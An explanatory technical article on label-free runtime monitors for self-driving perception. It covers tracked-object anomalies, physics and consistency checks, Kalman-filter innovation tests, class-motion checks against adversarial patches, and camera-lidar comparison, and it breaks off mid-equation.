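# Label-free runtime monitoring of self-driving perception: detecting unknown anomalies in tracked objects

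## What the monitor watches and what counts as an anomaly

A self-driving car's perception software turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of nearby road users. The planning software uses that list to decide how to drive. If the list gives the wrong speed for the car ahead or includes a pedestrian who does not exist, the planner may well act on the mistake. A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks the perception output while the car drives and flags whatever looks wrong or unfamiliar.

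A monitor in a self-driving car cannot check perception against the true state of the world, as monitors in much other software can, because nobody can supply the true position of every car at the moment the perception system reports it. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, conclude that a monitor has to find perception errors indirectly. It can compare one sensor with another, apply outside knowledge such as Newton's laws, check that results agree over time, or examine how the neural network reaches its decision. A collection of past failures would also help, but it would contain no examples of failures that nobody foresaw. This is the reason for *label-free* monitors, which engineers build without any examples marked as anomalous. The term describes only the monitor, since the perception system it watches has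 usually learned from many hand-labelled scenes.

### From sensor data to tracks

Self-driving systems commonly turn sensor data into an object list in two steps, an approach called tracking-by-detection. First, a detector processes a single frame, such as a camera image or lidar sweep, and puts a box around each road user it finds. A tracker then links the boxes across frames. For example, it matches a box 20 m away now with a box 25 m away half a second ago, assigns both to the same car, and tracks that car's position, speed and heading over time. If there are several sensors, a fusion step merges their results. The resulting object list has one entry for each road user the system estimates to be present. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) treats this list as the interface between perception and planning.

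This kind of monitor needs explicit objects, and not every car has an interface that provides them. Some developers now train a single "end-to-end" network that goes from sensor data to driving. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a vice president of the robotaxi company Waymo calls competitors' growing reliance on such systems a risk, though Waymo has a commercial interest in that view. Waymo's own design is a hybrid. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the components exchange learned numerical representations but also produce explicit objects, partly so that the car can validate its output while driving.

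*Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (Fertig, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues, 2026) turns the list into input for a learned monitor, which is trained with a self-supervised method called JEPA. The list holds N objects. Each object is a time series of T steps, with four values at each step: the position *x* and *y*, the speed *v* and the heading *ψ*. The coordinates are fixed to the ground, with the origin where the observing car started. The four values at one step are the object's state, and the whole series of 4 × T numbers is its track. Heading is the direction the object points, so a reversing car moves opposite to its heading.

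In the running example, a car drives straight ahead at 10 m/s and the perception system reports its state every 0.5 s. In one sample, the reported speed jumps to 15 m/s.

| Time (s) | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* (m) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 |
| *y* (m) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *v* (m/s) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | **15** | 10 | 10 | 10 |
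| *ψ* (degrees) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The positions still advance by 5 m per sample, as they should at 10 m/s, and only the one speed entry is wrong. An error of 5 m/s is large for an ordinary detector. In *nuScenes*, the paper that introduced the driving dataset of that name, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) report average velocity errors of 0.25 m/s for the best lidar-based entry in their 2019 detection challenge and 1.55 m/s for the best camera-only entry. Because these are averages, they don't show the occasional large errors that a monitor is meant to catch.

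### What can go wrong in an object list

Cheng and colleagues name four kinds of wrong output for a single frame: a missed object, a ghost object, a wrong class and a wrong size. A list that the system maintains over time can also contain a wrong state, like the speed in the example, or a swapped identity. In a swap, the tracker confuses two road users and continues each one's track with the other's data.

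| Error | What the object list holds | What a monitor might see in the tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | No entry for a real road user | Nothing, or a gap in an existing track |
| Ghost object | An entry with no real object behind it | A complete track, which may look quite ordinary |
| Wrong class | A pedestrian entered as a car | Motion that does not suit the class |
| Wrong size | A box too big or too small | A size that changes, or does not suit the class |
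| Wrong state | Position, speed or heading off | A jump, a slow drift or a constant offset |
| Swapped identity | Two road users under each other's identity | Two tracks that each jump to the other's path |

The first row is difficult for a monitor that examines tracks one at a time, because it has nothing to examine if an object never received a track. Missing a pedestrian is among the worst errors a perception system can make. Interrupted tracks are easier to detect because the gap is visible. Caesar and colleagues measure both the delay before a tracker first picks up an object and the longest gap afterwards, reasoning that many brief interruptions may be more acceptable than losing an object for several seconds.

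The four-value track format of Fertig and colleagues omits class and size, so a monitor that reads only those values can detect a wrong class or size only if the error also disturbs the motion.

### Errors and real oddities

Some accurate tracks look wrong. For example, a car reversing on a motorway moves in the opposite direction to its heading, and the perception system may have measured both its heading and its positions accurately.

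In a similar case in Phoenix on 11 December 2023, a Waymo car made contact with a pickup truck that was being towed backwards. The incident led to a software recall, described in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, on file with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Waymo (2024) adds that the pickup sat at a persistent angle across a centre turn lane and a traffic lane, and that a second Waymo car hit it a few minutes later. Nobody was hurt. Waymo attributed the incident to a wrong prediction of future motion, caused by the mismatch between the two trucks' orientations. The software that used the object list may therefore have gone wrong even though the list was accurate.

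Suppose instead that a detector mistakes the front of an ordinary car for its back. The list again shows a vehicle that points against its direction of travel. The two tracks can be numerically identical, and a monitor that receives only those numbers must give them the same score. More training on unlabelled tracks will not help, because the tracks don't show which way the vehicle really points. Distinguishing the two cases requires information from outside the track: a second sensor, a physical law that one of the two explanations would break, or a person who looks at the recording.

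An anomaly is therefore any track unlike those in the data on which engineers developed and tested the system, whether the cause is a perception error or real but unusual behaviour. The monitor should flag both, because the planner may handle either badly. A perception error calls for a better detector, while unusual behaviour, such as a vehicle travelling backwards, calls for software that allows for it.

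### Known and unknown, safe and hazardous

This definition of an anomaly comes from a safety standard. The older automotive standard ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A perception system can be free of such faults and still cause a crash because it is not good enough for the situation. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers these cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which it defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards due to *functional insufficiencies*. A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a limit of technical performance. It does harm only when a *triggering condition* in the traffic situation activates it. In the standard's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The system's weak recognition is the insufficiency, and the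 circumstance that led it to misread the sign is the triggering condition.

The standard sorts scenarios, meaning sequences of traffic situations, by whether the developers know of them and whether the vehicle behaves hazardously in them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Area 3 is the reason for monitoring cars on the road. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes the intended path of a scenario through the table. A simulation exposes an unsafe situation that nobody had considered (area 3), engineers record it and so make it known (area 2), and they then change the system until the risk is acceptable (area 1). There is a trap in picturing the work as shrinking an area, which Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road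 Traffic using Fleet Data*, point out: the size of an area stands for the number of scenarios in it, not for their risk. A single common and deadly scenario can outweigh thousands of rare scrapes. The 2022 edition also added a clause on the operation phase, after customers have started to use the function, and this is where a runtime monitor fits in. (What a manufacturer must report after approval is a matter for the discussion of alarms.)

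Fertig and colleagues turn the table into a rule that a program can apply. Anything the training and test data cover counts as known and therefore normal (areas 1 and 2), while anything they lack or represent too thinly counts as unknown and therefore anomalous (areas 3 and 4). Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) use much the same idea for whole scenes in *Connected Dependability Cage*. Their anomaly monitor checks whether a scene contains any object outside the training data's known distribution, and it also needs no manual labels in advance.

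The rule is practical because it requires only ordinary recordings. However, it ignores the table's "hazardous" column, so a street sweeper that weaves harmlessly along the kerb may raise an alarm, while a driver who cuts in dangerously close may not, because drivers do that every day. Fertig and colleagues justify the rule by assuming that the vehicle can handle the data from its training and test phases. That is optimistic for area 2, the known scenarios in which the vehicle behaves hazardously, because the vehicle handles them acceptably only after the engineers have finished their work on them.

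The standard classifies scenarios, with all their participants, whereas a track-level monitor classifies one object at a time. For example, two cars on a collision course can each have an ordinary track until shortly before they meet.

The most serious omission is errors that are common in the development data. If a tracker overestimates the speed of every car during the first second after it appears, thousands of training tracks will begin that way. The monitor will learn the pattern as normal, and a track that begins correctly would, if anything, look suspicious. The monitor of Fertig and colleagues has this weakness because it is trained on tracks from FocalFormer3D, a lidar-based perception method, rather than on human annotations. All of those tracks are treated as normal, including any mistakes the method makes regularly. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*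 (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) distinguishes generalisation errors, which a network makes on familiar kinds of input, from out-of-distribution errors, which occur on input unlike the training data. Defining anomalies by unfamiliarity targets out-of-distribution errors, and catches a generalisation error only when the resulting track looks unusual.

### Where to attach the monitor

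A monitor can read other data instead of the object list. The survey by Schotschneider and colleagues sorts monitors by whether they connect to the neural network's input, internal activations or output.

Input monitors check whether the sensor data look unfamiliar. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) pass each camera image through a large pretrained vision model, fit a statistical distribution to the features of the training images, and flag new images that fall in low-density regions of that distribution. The method needs no anomalous examples, and their tests include fog, night and unexpected objects on the road. It can raise a flag before the detector makes a mistake, but it can also flag images that the detector handles correctly. Schotschneider and colleagues judge input monitors effective for obvious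 anomalies and less effective for subtle ones.

Internal activations are closer to the cause of an error. One early method in the survey, by Henzinger and colleagues, records the range of values that each neuron in a hidden layer takes during training and flags values outside that range. Another, by Yatbaz and colleagues, uses the activations of lidar-based detectors to find missed objects, which leave no track. The drawbacks are that these methods need extra computation and access to the detector's internals, which a carmaker that buys its detector from a supplier may not have.

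Monitors that watch the network's output are the easiest to deploy because they don't require access to its internals or training data. Many rely on the network's stated confidence, which is unreliable. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then showed it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It classified around 4,000 of them as digits with a probability of at least 0.95.

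An object-list monitor belongs in the output group but sits further downstream than the survey's examples. Most of the sixteen monitors in the survey's overview deal with image classification or object detection, and none is designed for multi-object tracking. The detector, the tracker and any fusion step all affect a track, so a monitor that checks tracks can detect faults from each of them without depending on one type of sensor. However, it has less detail to work with, since a track's four numbers per time step retain nothing of the image. It also needs time to collect samples. Fertig and colleagues use tracks of at least eight samples, as in the example above, which span 3.5 s at two samples per second. A car at 10 m/s covers 35 m in that time. This would be slow for emergency braking, but their monitor only records objects for later analysis and does not intervene in the driving.

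Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that no single monitor can cover every risk. Missed objects alone are reason enough to pair an object-list monitor with other monitors.

### The nuScenes dataset

Because "normal" means "covered by the development data", what a label-free monitor treats as normal traffic depends on the recordings used to develop it. Fertig and colleagues use nuScenes, which Caesar and colleagues recorded in Boston and Singapore with two small electric cars. Each car carried six cameras, five radars and one lidar. The dataset has 1,000 scenes of 20 s each, about five and a half hours in total. The sensors record between 12 and 20 times a second, but human annotators marked the objects only twice a second, so the running example uses a 0.5 s step. At each of the roughly 40,000 annotated moments, they drew a three-dimensional box around every visible object from 23 classes,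 on average 20 vehicles and 7 pedestrians.

Caesar and colleagues picked the scenes by hand from 15 hours of recordings because they showed something interesting, such as busy junctions, construction sites, jaywalkers or drivers doing something wrong. The data therefore contain more misbehaviour per hour than average traffic, and a monitor fitted to them may treat some of it as normal. It could well flag a car driving at a steady 120 km/h on an empty motorway as an anomaly, because the recording cars averaged 16 km/h. Rare objects are a further difficulty, since the most common class has about 10,000 times as many annotations as the least common.

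None of the annotations marks a track as anomalous. Fertig and colleagues know of no public driving dataset with such labels for object states, so they had to create their own anomalies to test their monitor.

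## Checks from the laws of motion and the tracker's own statistics

The simplest monitor needs no training and only tests whether a physical object could have moved as the track reports. In the running example, the reported speed rises from 10 to 15 m/s in 0.5 s, which implies an acceleration of 5 / 0.5 = 10 m/s². Tyre grip limits how hard a car can speed up, brake or turn, and on dry asphalt that limit is close to the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s². The reported acceleration is therefore right at the limit of what is physically possible. Few road cars have the power to reach the grip limit when speeding up, so speeding up at 10 m/s² is more suspicious than braking at 10 m/s².

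The positions settle the matter. If the speed had climbed steadily from 10 to 15 m/s, the car would have averaged 12.5 m/s and covered 6.25 m. It covered 5 m. A monitor can compute this mismatch for every pair of neighbouring samples:

mismatch = (distance between the two positions) / Δt − (average of the two reported speeds)

Here Δt is the time between samples. The result is 10 − 12.5 = −2.5 m/s on both sides of the wrong entry and zero elsewhere. This check needs no assumption about engines or tyres, because it compares two parts of the same track.

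The mismatch is tiny in clean data. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) compares stored speed with position-derived speed for vehicles filmed from the air over an expressway in Nanjing, and finds a root-mean-square difference of 0.052 m/s. In another aerial collection, *The Swarm Intelligence Freeway-Urban Trajectories (SWIFTraj) Dataset* (2026), the speed error stays within ±0.3 m/s across 8,242 vehicles. A mismatch of 2.5 m/s would stand out in either dataset. The Nanjing tracks also rarely break the acceleration limit, with only 0.046% of frames exceeding 8 m/s² in either direction. But those tracks show signs of earlier smoothing, whereas a car has to work with its tracker's output at that moment.

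### Why the rules also fire on normal tracks

Computing speed from positions requires dividing by a short time interval, and computing acceleration requires dividing by it twice. If each reported position has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the error in a speed computed from two positions has standard deviation √2 σ/Δt, and the error in an acceleration computed from three has √6 σ/Δt². With σ = 0.5 m and two samples per second, these are 1.4 m/s and 4.9 m/s². A limit of 8 m/s² would then flag about one sample in ten for a car driving at constant speed. At ten samples per second, the acceleration error would exceed 120 m/s², making the limit useless. Real trackers smooth their output, which makes neighbouring errors similar, so they partly cancel, but smoothing also blurs real sudden changes.

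In *Comparing Monocular and Multi-View 3D Pedestrian Reconstruction Strategies for Urban Intersection Sensing*, Mariani, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) tracked pedestrians at intersections with roadside cameras and took 12.4 m/s, the fastest human sprint on record, as the physical limit. Frame-to-frame speeds exceeded this limit 1.36% of the time with a single camera and a learned body model, and 4.05% of the time with several calibrated cameras. The causes were ordinary tracking problems, namely two people joined into one track, jitter in the estimated distance, and unstable geometry where camera views met at poor angles.

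The rule correctly flags all of those readings, since no pedestrian moved that fast. But it makes a poor alarm, because if a tracker jitters like this every day, the development data contain the same jitter, and it doesn't count as an anomaly. Training data can break physical limits as well. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies five limits to driving trajectories. One is a friction circle, which caps combined braking and cornering by requiring √(a_long² + a_lat²) to stay below what the tyres can deliver. In four of the paper's scenario types, only 84% to 96% of the training trajectories pass all five.

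There are two obvious remedies, but both let some faults through. Engineers can loosen the acceleration limit, but even at 8 m/s² with samples 0.5 s apart, any speed error under 4 m/s passes. They can also summarise the track before testing it. When Mariani and colleagues used each track's median speed, only 1 of their 878 multi-camera tracks stayed above the sprint limit, though 1.5% of single-camera tracks still did. However, taking the median also hides the kind of fault in the running example, where the median speed is a plausible 10 m/s.

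These rules cannot, at any setting, catch a ghost object that moves at a steady speed or a position that is always 2 m too far to the left. Few methods would catch sudden jumps with less computation, so it is unfortunate that Fertig and colleagues did not include such a rule in their nuScenes comparison.

### Hand-written assertions

Physical limits concern the motion of one object. Engineers also know things about how object lists should behave, and they can write these down as short programs. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, call such a program a *model assertion*: a function that reads a model's inputs and outputs and returns a severity score, with zero meaning no complaint. They wrote three for vehicles in street video:

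- *Flicker*: an object should not vanish and come back within a short time T.
- *Appear*: an object should not show up for less than T and then vanish.
- *Multibox*: three vehicle boxes should not overlap heavily.

The flicker and appear checks both follow from the rule that an object may change between present and absent at most once in any window of T seconds. A car entering the picture makes one change, which is allowed, but a car that enters, vanishes and returns within the window makes three, which breaks the rule.

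None of these assertions took more than 60 lines of code. Kang and colleagues tested them on a night-time street video by checking 50 random alarms from each by hand. The detector's output was wrong in 96% of the flicker alarms, 88% of the appear alarms and all of the multibox alarms. The detector had been very confident in some of its errors, up to the 94th percentile of all its boxes, so a monitor that relies on the detector's confidence would have missed them. Kang and colleagues also filled in the flickering boxes automatically and retrained the detector on 1,000 frames, 750 of which had triggered the flicker assertion. Its mean average precision, a standard score for detectors, rose from 34.4 to 49.9 without any new human labels.

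Checking a sample of alarms shows how many are right, but not how many errors raised no alarm, which Kang and colleagues did not measure. The flicker check is also necessarily delayed, because a flicker looks the same as a real departure until the object comes back. It needs frequent samples too. Kang and colleagues left the flicker and appear checks out of their nuScenes experiment because two annotated frames per second were too few.

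The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) classifies such assertions as consistency checking and notes that the constraints can also be learned from data. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021) did this with KITTI, a German driving dataset, in *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions*. They divided the camera image into 54 regions and recorded, for each class, the regions where human annotators had marked it and the range of box sizes in each. Their monitor caught a traffic light that the detector had labelled as a van, because no annotated van in that region was that small. To find objects whose class label changed, they linked boxes with a tracker that ignores class and then compared the labels. A tracker that links only boxes of the same class would have recorded a car relabelled as a van as one object leaving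 and another arriving.

Chen and colleagues first tested the monitor by altering correct labels. It found all 180 changed classes, with 2 false alarms, and 109 of 112 deleted objects, with 10 false alarms. It did less well on wrong locations, finding 27 of 34 with 5 false alarms, and they attributed this to too little variety in the training scenes. They then ran the monitor on a real detector's output in five scenes and checked the alarms by hand. Of the 565 alarms for lost objects, 486 (86%) were correct. The check reacts when an object disappears where objects don't normally disappear, but not to an object that the detector never found.

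### Rules in temporal logic

As assertions multiply, it gets hard to be sure what each one means, especially when it refers to several objects at several times. Temporal logic is a formal language for such statements. It adds operators like "always", "eventually" and "in the previous frame" to ordinary logic. A general program can then check any formula in the language. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a monitor of this kind for perception output. Its formulas can refer to objects by identity and compare their classes, confidence values and boxes.

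One of their two example specifications demands consistent detections. In words: if the detector is confident about an object that is well inside the image, the same object must also have been in the previous frame, with nearly as much confidence. In symbols, slightly simplified:

∀ id₁ : ( P(id₁) > 0.8 ∧ Inside(id₁) ) ⇒ Prev( ∃ id₂ : id₂ = id₁ ∧ P(id₂) > 0.7 )

The sign ∀ means "for every object in the current frame", P is the detector's confidence, ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". Inside stands for four comparisons that require the box to be away from the image edges, where objects enter and leave naturally. Prev moves the evaluation back one frame, and ∃ means "there is an object".

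Normal traffic can violate the formula, even though it is precise. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van may first appear in the middle of the image, and if the detector is immediately confident, the rule flags a correct detection. The other specification requires an object's box to overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30% of its area. This is sensible for video, but for boxes seen from above at two samples per second, it would fail throughout the running example because the car moves 5 m between samples. That is more than the length of many cars, so successive boxes may not touch.

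Balakrishnan and colleagues connected the tool to the driving simulator CARLA and staged situations in which perception often fails, such as a cyclist crossing a dark road. Checking the consistent-detection rule took 7 microseconds with two objects and 540 with ten. This is easily fast enough, although the time grows exponentially with the number of object identities in a formula. The paper gives no figures for how many perception errors the rules caught or how many false alarms they raised.

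Such rules need explicit quantities like boxes and confidence values. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, write them over embeddings instead, the lists of numbers into which a trained encoder turns an observation. An engineer supplies reference images of some situation, say a robot close to an obstacle, and the encoder turns them into target embeddings. The basic statement "the robot is close to the obstacle" then holds at time t if

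min over targets g of d( z_t , z_g ) ≤ ε

where z_t is the current embedding, z_g a target, d a distance and ε a threshold. The usual temporal operators combine such statements. In a worked example, the distances at four successive moments are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, with a threshold of 0.409. The rule "always close to the target" holds for three steps and fails at the fourth.

Kapoor and colleagues tested this on a simulated car moving in two dimensions and on robot arms, both simulated and real. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms or detections that are right) and recall (the share of real events found) into a number between 0 and 1. The average F1 on three simulated robot-arm tasks was 0.817. Two simpler methods that only model successful runs reached 0.790 and 0.751, so the gain from naming a target was modest. None of the tests used the object list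 of a self-driving car. The method also currently needs labels, because Kapoor and colleagues set the thresholds on trajectories with a correct answer marked at each step. A more basic obstacle to detecting failures nobody foresaw is that an engineer has to know a situation to supply a picture of it.

### The normalized innovation squared

The rules so far use fixed limits, which are too strict for a noisy sensor and too lax for a precise one. Many trackers already keep a running estimate of how large their errors should be, and a monitor can use that estimate instead.

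The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which alternates between predicting an object's state and correcting the prediction with a new measurement. Griebel, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic*, set out the equations. The filter assumes that the true state x moves according to a known linear model plus random noise, and that the sensor measures z = Hx + w. The matrix H picks out the measured quantities, such as position, and w is sensor noise with covariance R. (A covariance matrix holds the variance of each quantity and how the errors vary together.) Before the measurement arrives, the filter has a predicted state x̂ with covariance P. The *residual*, or innovation, is the difference between the measurement and what the filter expected:

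γ = z − Hx̂

Substituting z = Hx + w gives γ = H(x − x̂) + w. The residual therefore has two sources, an error in the prediction and noise in the sensor. They are independent, so their covariances add up:

S = HPHᵀ + R

A residual of 1.5 m means little if S is large and a lot if S is small. The *normalized innovation squared* (NIS) puts the residual on a common scale:

NIS = γᵀ S⁻¹ γ

If the filter's assumptions hold, γ has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance S. Multiplying γ by S^(−1/2) gives m independent standard normal numbers, where m is the number of measured quantities. The NIS is the sum of their squares, so it follows a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom. For a position in the plane, m is 2 and the probability that the NIS exceeds a value q is e^(−q/2). Setting this probability to 5% gives a limit of −2 ln 0.05 ≈ 5.99, and setting it to 1% gives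 9.21.

Suppose the residual is (1.5, 0) m and S has a variance of 0.25 m² on each axis, with no correlation between them. Then

NIS = 1.5² / 0.25 + 0² / 0.25 = 9

This score is above the 95% limit and just below the 99% limit. About one healthy measurement in 90 would score at least as high, so whether to raise an alarm depends on how many false alarms are tolerable. An average nuScenes moment contains 27 road users. Testing each of them twice a second at the 95% limit would produce nearly three false alarms per second, even with a perfect filter.

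Summing NIS values over several steps can reveal a small, persistent error that the single-step test misses, though it takes longer to respond. The sum of K successive values follows a chi-squared distribution with K × m degrees of freedom. For ten steps of two-dimensional measurements (m = 2), the 95% limit on the sum is 31.4. Ten values of 4 would each pass the single-step test, but their sum of 40 would exceed this limit.

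The NIS tests whether measurements agree with the filter's assumptions, which is not quite the same as testing whether the track is correct. In one simulation by Griebel and colleagues, a vehicle brakes from 35 to 5 m/s while the filter assumes a nearly constant velocity. The time-averaged NIS leaves its 95% interval during the braking and again when the vehicle accelerates, even though nothing is wrong with the sensors or the driving. Engineers can allow for manoeuvres by assuming more random motion, but this enlarges S and makes the test less sensitive to real errors.

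In the running example, whether the NIS detects the wrong speed depends on where the error arose. If the filter's own estimate were 15 m/s, it would predict an advance of 7.5 m, and the next measurement would show 5 m. With the same S as above, the residual of −2.5 m gives a NIS of 25, clearly high enough to raise an alarm. If the error arose after the filter, when another program wrote the object list, the residuals and the NIS would stay normal. Comparing the speed with the positions catches the error in both cases.

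The test requires γ and S, but an object list of positions, speeds and headings contains neither. A monitor could run a second Kalman filter on the listed positions to compute them. However, the tracker has already smoothed those positions, so their errors are correlated from one step to the next and the chi-squared limits don't apply. Engineers would have to set new limits using recorded tracks.

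### How much evidence is behind a score

A time-averaged NIS of 3 could come from two measurements or two hundred. The chi-squared limits account for the number of measurements, but the score alone doesn't include it. Griebel and colleagues address this with *subjective logic*, an extension of probability theory that gives each statement an explicit amount of uncertainty due to lack of evidence.

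Their method scales each residual as the NIS does and sorts it into one of several bins, as in a histogram. The result is an *opinion*, which consists of a belief mass for each bin and an uncertainty u, all summing to 1. With no evidence, u = 1. If old evidence keeps its full weight, u falls to W/(W + n) after n measurements with W bins. With five bins, u would be 0.38 after the eight samples of the running example and 0.125 after 35 samples.

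The monitor then compares this opinion with the Gaussian distribution that the filter assumes. The *degree of conflict* between two opinions A and B is

DC = (distance between their probabilities) × (1 − u_A) × (1 − u_B)

The assumed distribution is treated as certain, so its factor is 1. If the probabilities are 0.6 apart, the conflict is 0.12 when u is 0.8 and 0.54 when u is 0.1. A short, odd-looking track therefore gets a low score, but its high u shows that the score is low because there is little evidence, so it should not be taken as a sign that the track is normal.

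The method detects changes by keeping a short-term opinion, based on the last 35 measurements, alongside a long-term one. It discards the long-term opinion if the two conflict too strongly. In simulations with two position sensors, it followed sudden jumps in sensor noise about as well as the time-averaged NIS, with sharper edges. When one sensor's noise drifted from 1 to 3 m, the method needed about 40 steps to separate it clearly from the healthy sensor. It also reacted when the vehicle braked, so, like the NIS, it can mistake a manoeuvre for a fault. The 35-measurement window suits fast sensors. At two samples per second, it would last 17.5 s, almost a whole nuScenes scene.

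In *Self-Assessment for Single-Object Tracking in Clutter Using Subjective Logic*, Griebel, Müller and colleagues (2022) extended the method to sensors that sometimes miss the object and sometimes report things that aren't there (clutter). The extended method gives an overall score and separate scores for measurement noise, how often the tracker finds a matching measurement (association), and the amount of clutter. They simulated three sensors tracking one object, disturbed only sensor 1, and averaged the results over 200 runs.

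| Change to sensor 1 | Time-averaged NIS | Subjective-logic scores |
|---|---|---|
| Four times the measurement noise | Crosses its limit sooner, but does so for healthy sensor 2 as well | Association, overall and measurement scores cross; sensor 2 stays below |
| Half the clutter | No detection | Clutter score crosses quickly |
| Chance of detecting the object falls from 0.9 to 0.6 | Rises only gradually | Association score crosses quickly; overall score stays below |

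The main benefit of the separate scores is that they let an engineer identify which assumption failed. The evidence is limited to simulations of a single object, in which the simulated world matched the filter's model except for the planned disturbance. The scores also address a narrower problem than finding odd tracks. They are good at showing that fog has degraded a camera, but they need many measurements, and a single wrong speed in an otherwise normal track would barely change them.

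### Does the object move like its class?

The checks on motion and residuals cannot detect a wrong class label on a smooth, consistent track. For example, a track labeled as a pedestrian can move at 10 m/s and still pass even the check against human physical limits, because 10 m/s is below the world sprint record. But that speed is typical of a car and far above the median walking speeds of 1.3 to 1.5 m/s that Mariani and colleagues measured.

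*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, USENIX Security 2023) turned this idea into a monitor called PercepGuard, designed to detect attacks. For example, an attacker could mount a screen on the back of a truck and show a pattern that makes the detector in the car behind report a person, which might cause that car to brake hard on a highway. PercepGuard uses an LSTM, a type of neural network that reads a sequence step by step, to predict the object's class from the centre, height and width of its box in successive video frames, without using the pixels. If the prediction differs from the detector's class, the monitor raises an alarm. The network learns from ordinary tracks with class labels, so it needs no examples of attacks.

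PercepGuard wrongly flagged 5% of normal objects on BDD100K, a large collection of American driving videos, and 8% on simulated CARLA scenes. Five frames were enough for a decision. Man and colleagues convert this to 0.17 s at 30 frames per second, but their test videos had five frames per second, so each decision used about one second of motion.

The monitor detected at least 99.6% of the successful attacks by attackers who didn't know about it. Attackers who knew its inner workings could also distort the shape of the box, for example from wide to tall, and detection fell to 85.7% with the largest patches. Man and colleagues then added the speed of the observing car and the relative speed of the object, and detection rose to 99.4%. These speeds can rule out, for example, that an object staying just ahead of a car doing 60 km/h is a pedestrian, whatever the shape of its box. But the 85.7%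 was measured on the BDD100K dataset and the 99.4% on CARLA, so the added speeds may not account for the whole improvement. Detection dropped to 73% if the attacker could also falsify the speed sensor and the lidar.

In driving tests with a real screen and a projector, PercepGuard also caught 43 of 45 attacks. In both misses the vehicles were moving at only 2 mph, which is a plausible speed for a pedestrian. The monitor can only work when the classes in question move differently, and a truck and a person move too similarly at walking pace. It also cannot help with objects that an attacker has made invisible.

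The same comparison should also work for classification errors that no attack caused, though Man and colleagues tested it mainly against attacks. False alarms would be the problem, because at a rate of 5%, a scene with 27 road users would contain one or two wrongly flagged objects at almost any moment. The method also needs a class for every object, and the four-value tracks of Fertig and colleagues don't include one.

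## Comparing independent estimates of the same object

Checking tracks cannot reveal a pedestrian who never entered the object list. Finding that pedestrian requires another estimate of the same surroundings, made in a different way. If the camera software lists a pedestrian 20 m ahead and the lidar software lists nobody there, we can tell that one of them is wrong without knowing whether the pedestrian is really there.

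A little algebra shows why this works and where it stops working. Let s be the true value of some quantity, such as the speed of a car. One source reports a = s + e_a and another reports b = s + e_b, where e_a and e_b are their errors. The monitor computes

d = a − b = (s + e_a) − (s + e_b) = e_a − e_b

The true value cancels out of the difference d, so the monitor doesn't need it. If the camera gives the car in the running example a speed of 15 m/s and the lidar gives it 10 m/s, d is 5 m/s. A position that is always 2 m too far to the left, which no motion rule can detect, also shows up in d unless the other source has the same offset. But d doesn't show which source is wrong, and it is zero whenever both make the same error, however large.

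A comparison is more useful when the two estimates are produced in different ways. The innovation test of a Kalman filter is a weak comparison because the filter's prediction comes from earlier measurements by the same sensor. Another, which Fertig and colleagues mention in their review of earlier work, is to run a detector on a lidar sweep and on a flipped copy of it, and look for inconsistencies. This needs no second sensor, but a network that has never learned to recognise a fallen tree will probably miss it both times. Separate sensors share fewer weaknesses but cost more.

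### Differences between camera and lidar tracks

*Intelligent Anomaly Recording*, a conference poster by Fertig and Botsch, sketches the most direct design. Each sensor gets its own object list, a network learns the patterns in which the lists differ, and those patterns later trigger the recording of unusual scenes. *Clustering and Anomaly Detection in Embedding Spaces for the Validation of Automotive Sensors* (Fertig, Balasubramanian and Botsch, 2024) builds such a system and tests it on camera and lidar data from nuScenes.

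The monitor needs to learn which values of d are normal because they vary too much for a single fixed limit. A camera has to infer distance from the image, and its error grows with distance. A lidar measures distance directly but gets only a few points back from a remote object. A difference of 2 m may be routine for a car 60 m away but serious for one 10 m away. How d changes over time also matters, because a constant offset, a slow drift and a brief jump have different causes.

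Fertig, Balasubramanian and Botsch therefore feed the differences between the two sensors' state estimates into an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the input from that list. Theirs combines an LSTM with a Transformer, a type of network that relates every time step to every other, so that it can process tracks of different lengths. The compressed list is the embedding. They also shape the embeddings to suit k-means, a clustering method that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres. The usual way to do this is to minimise a sum of two terms:

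‖D − D̂‖² + λ‖z − c‖²

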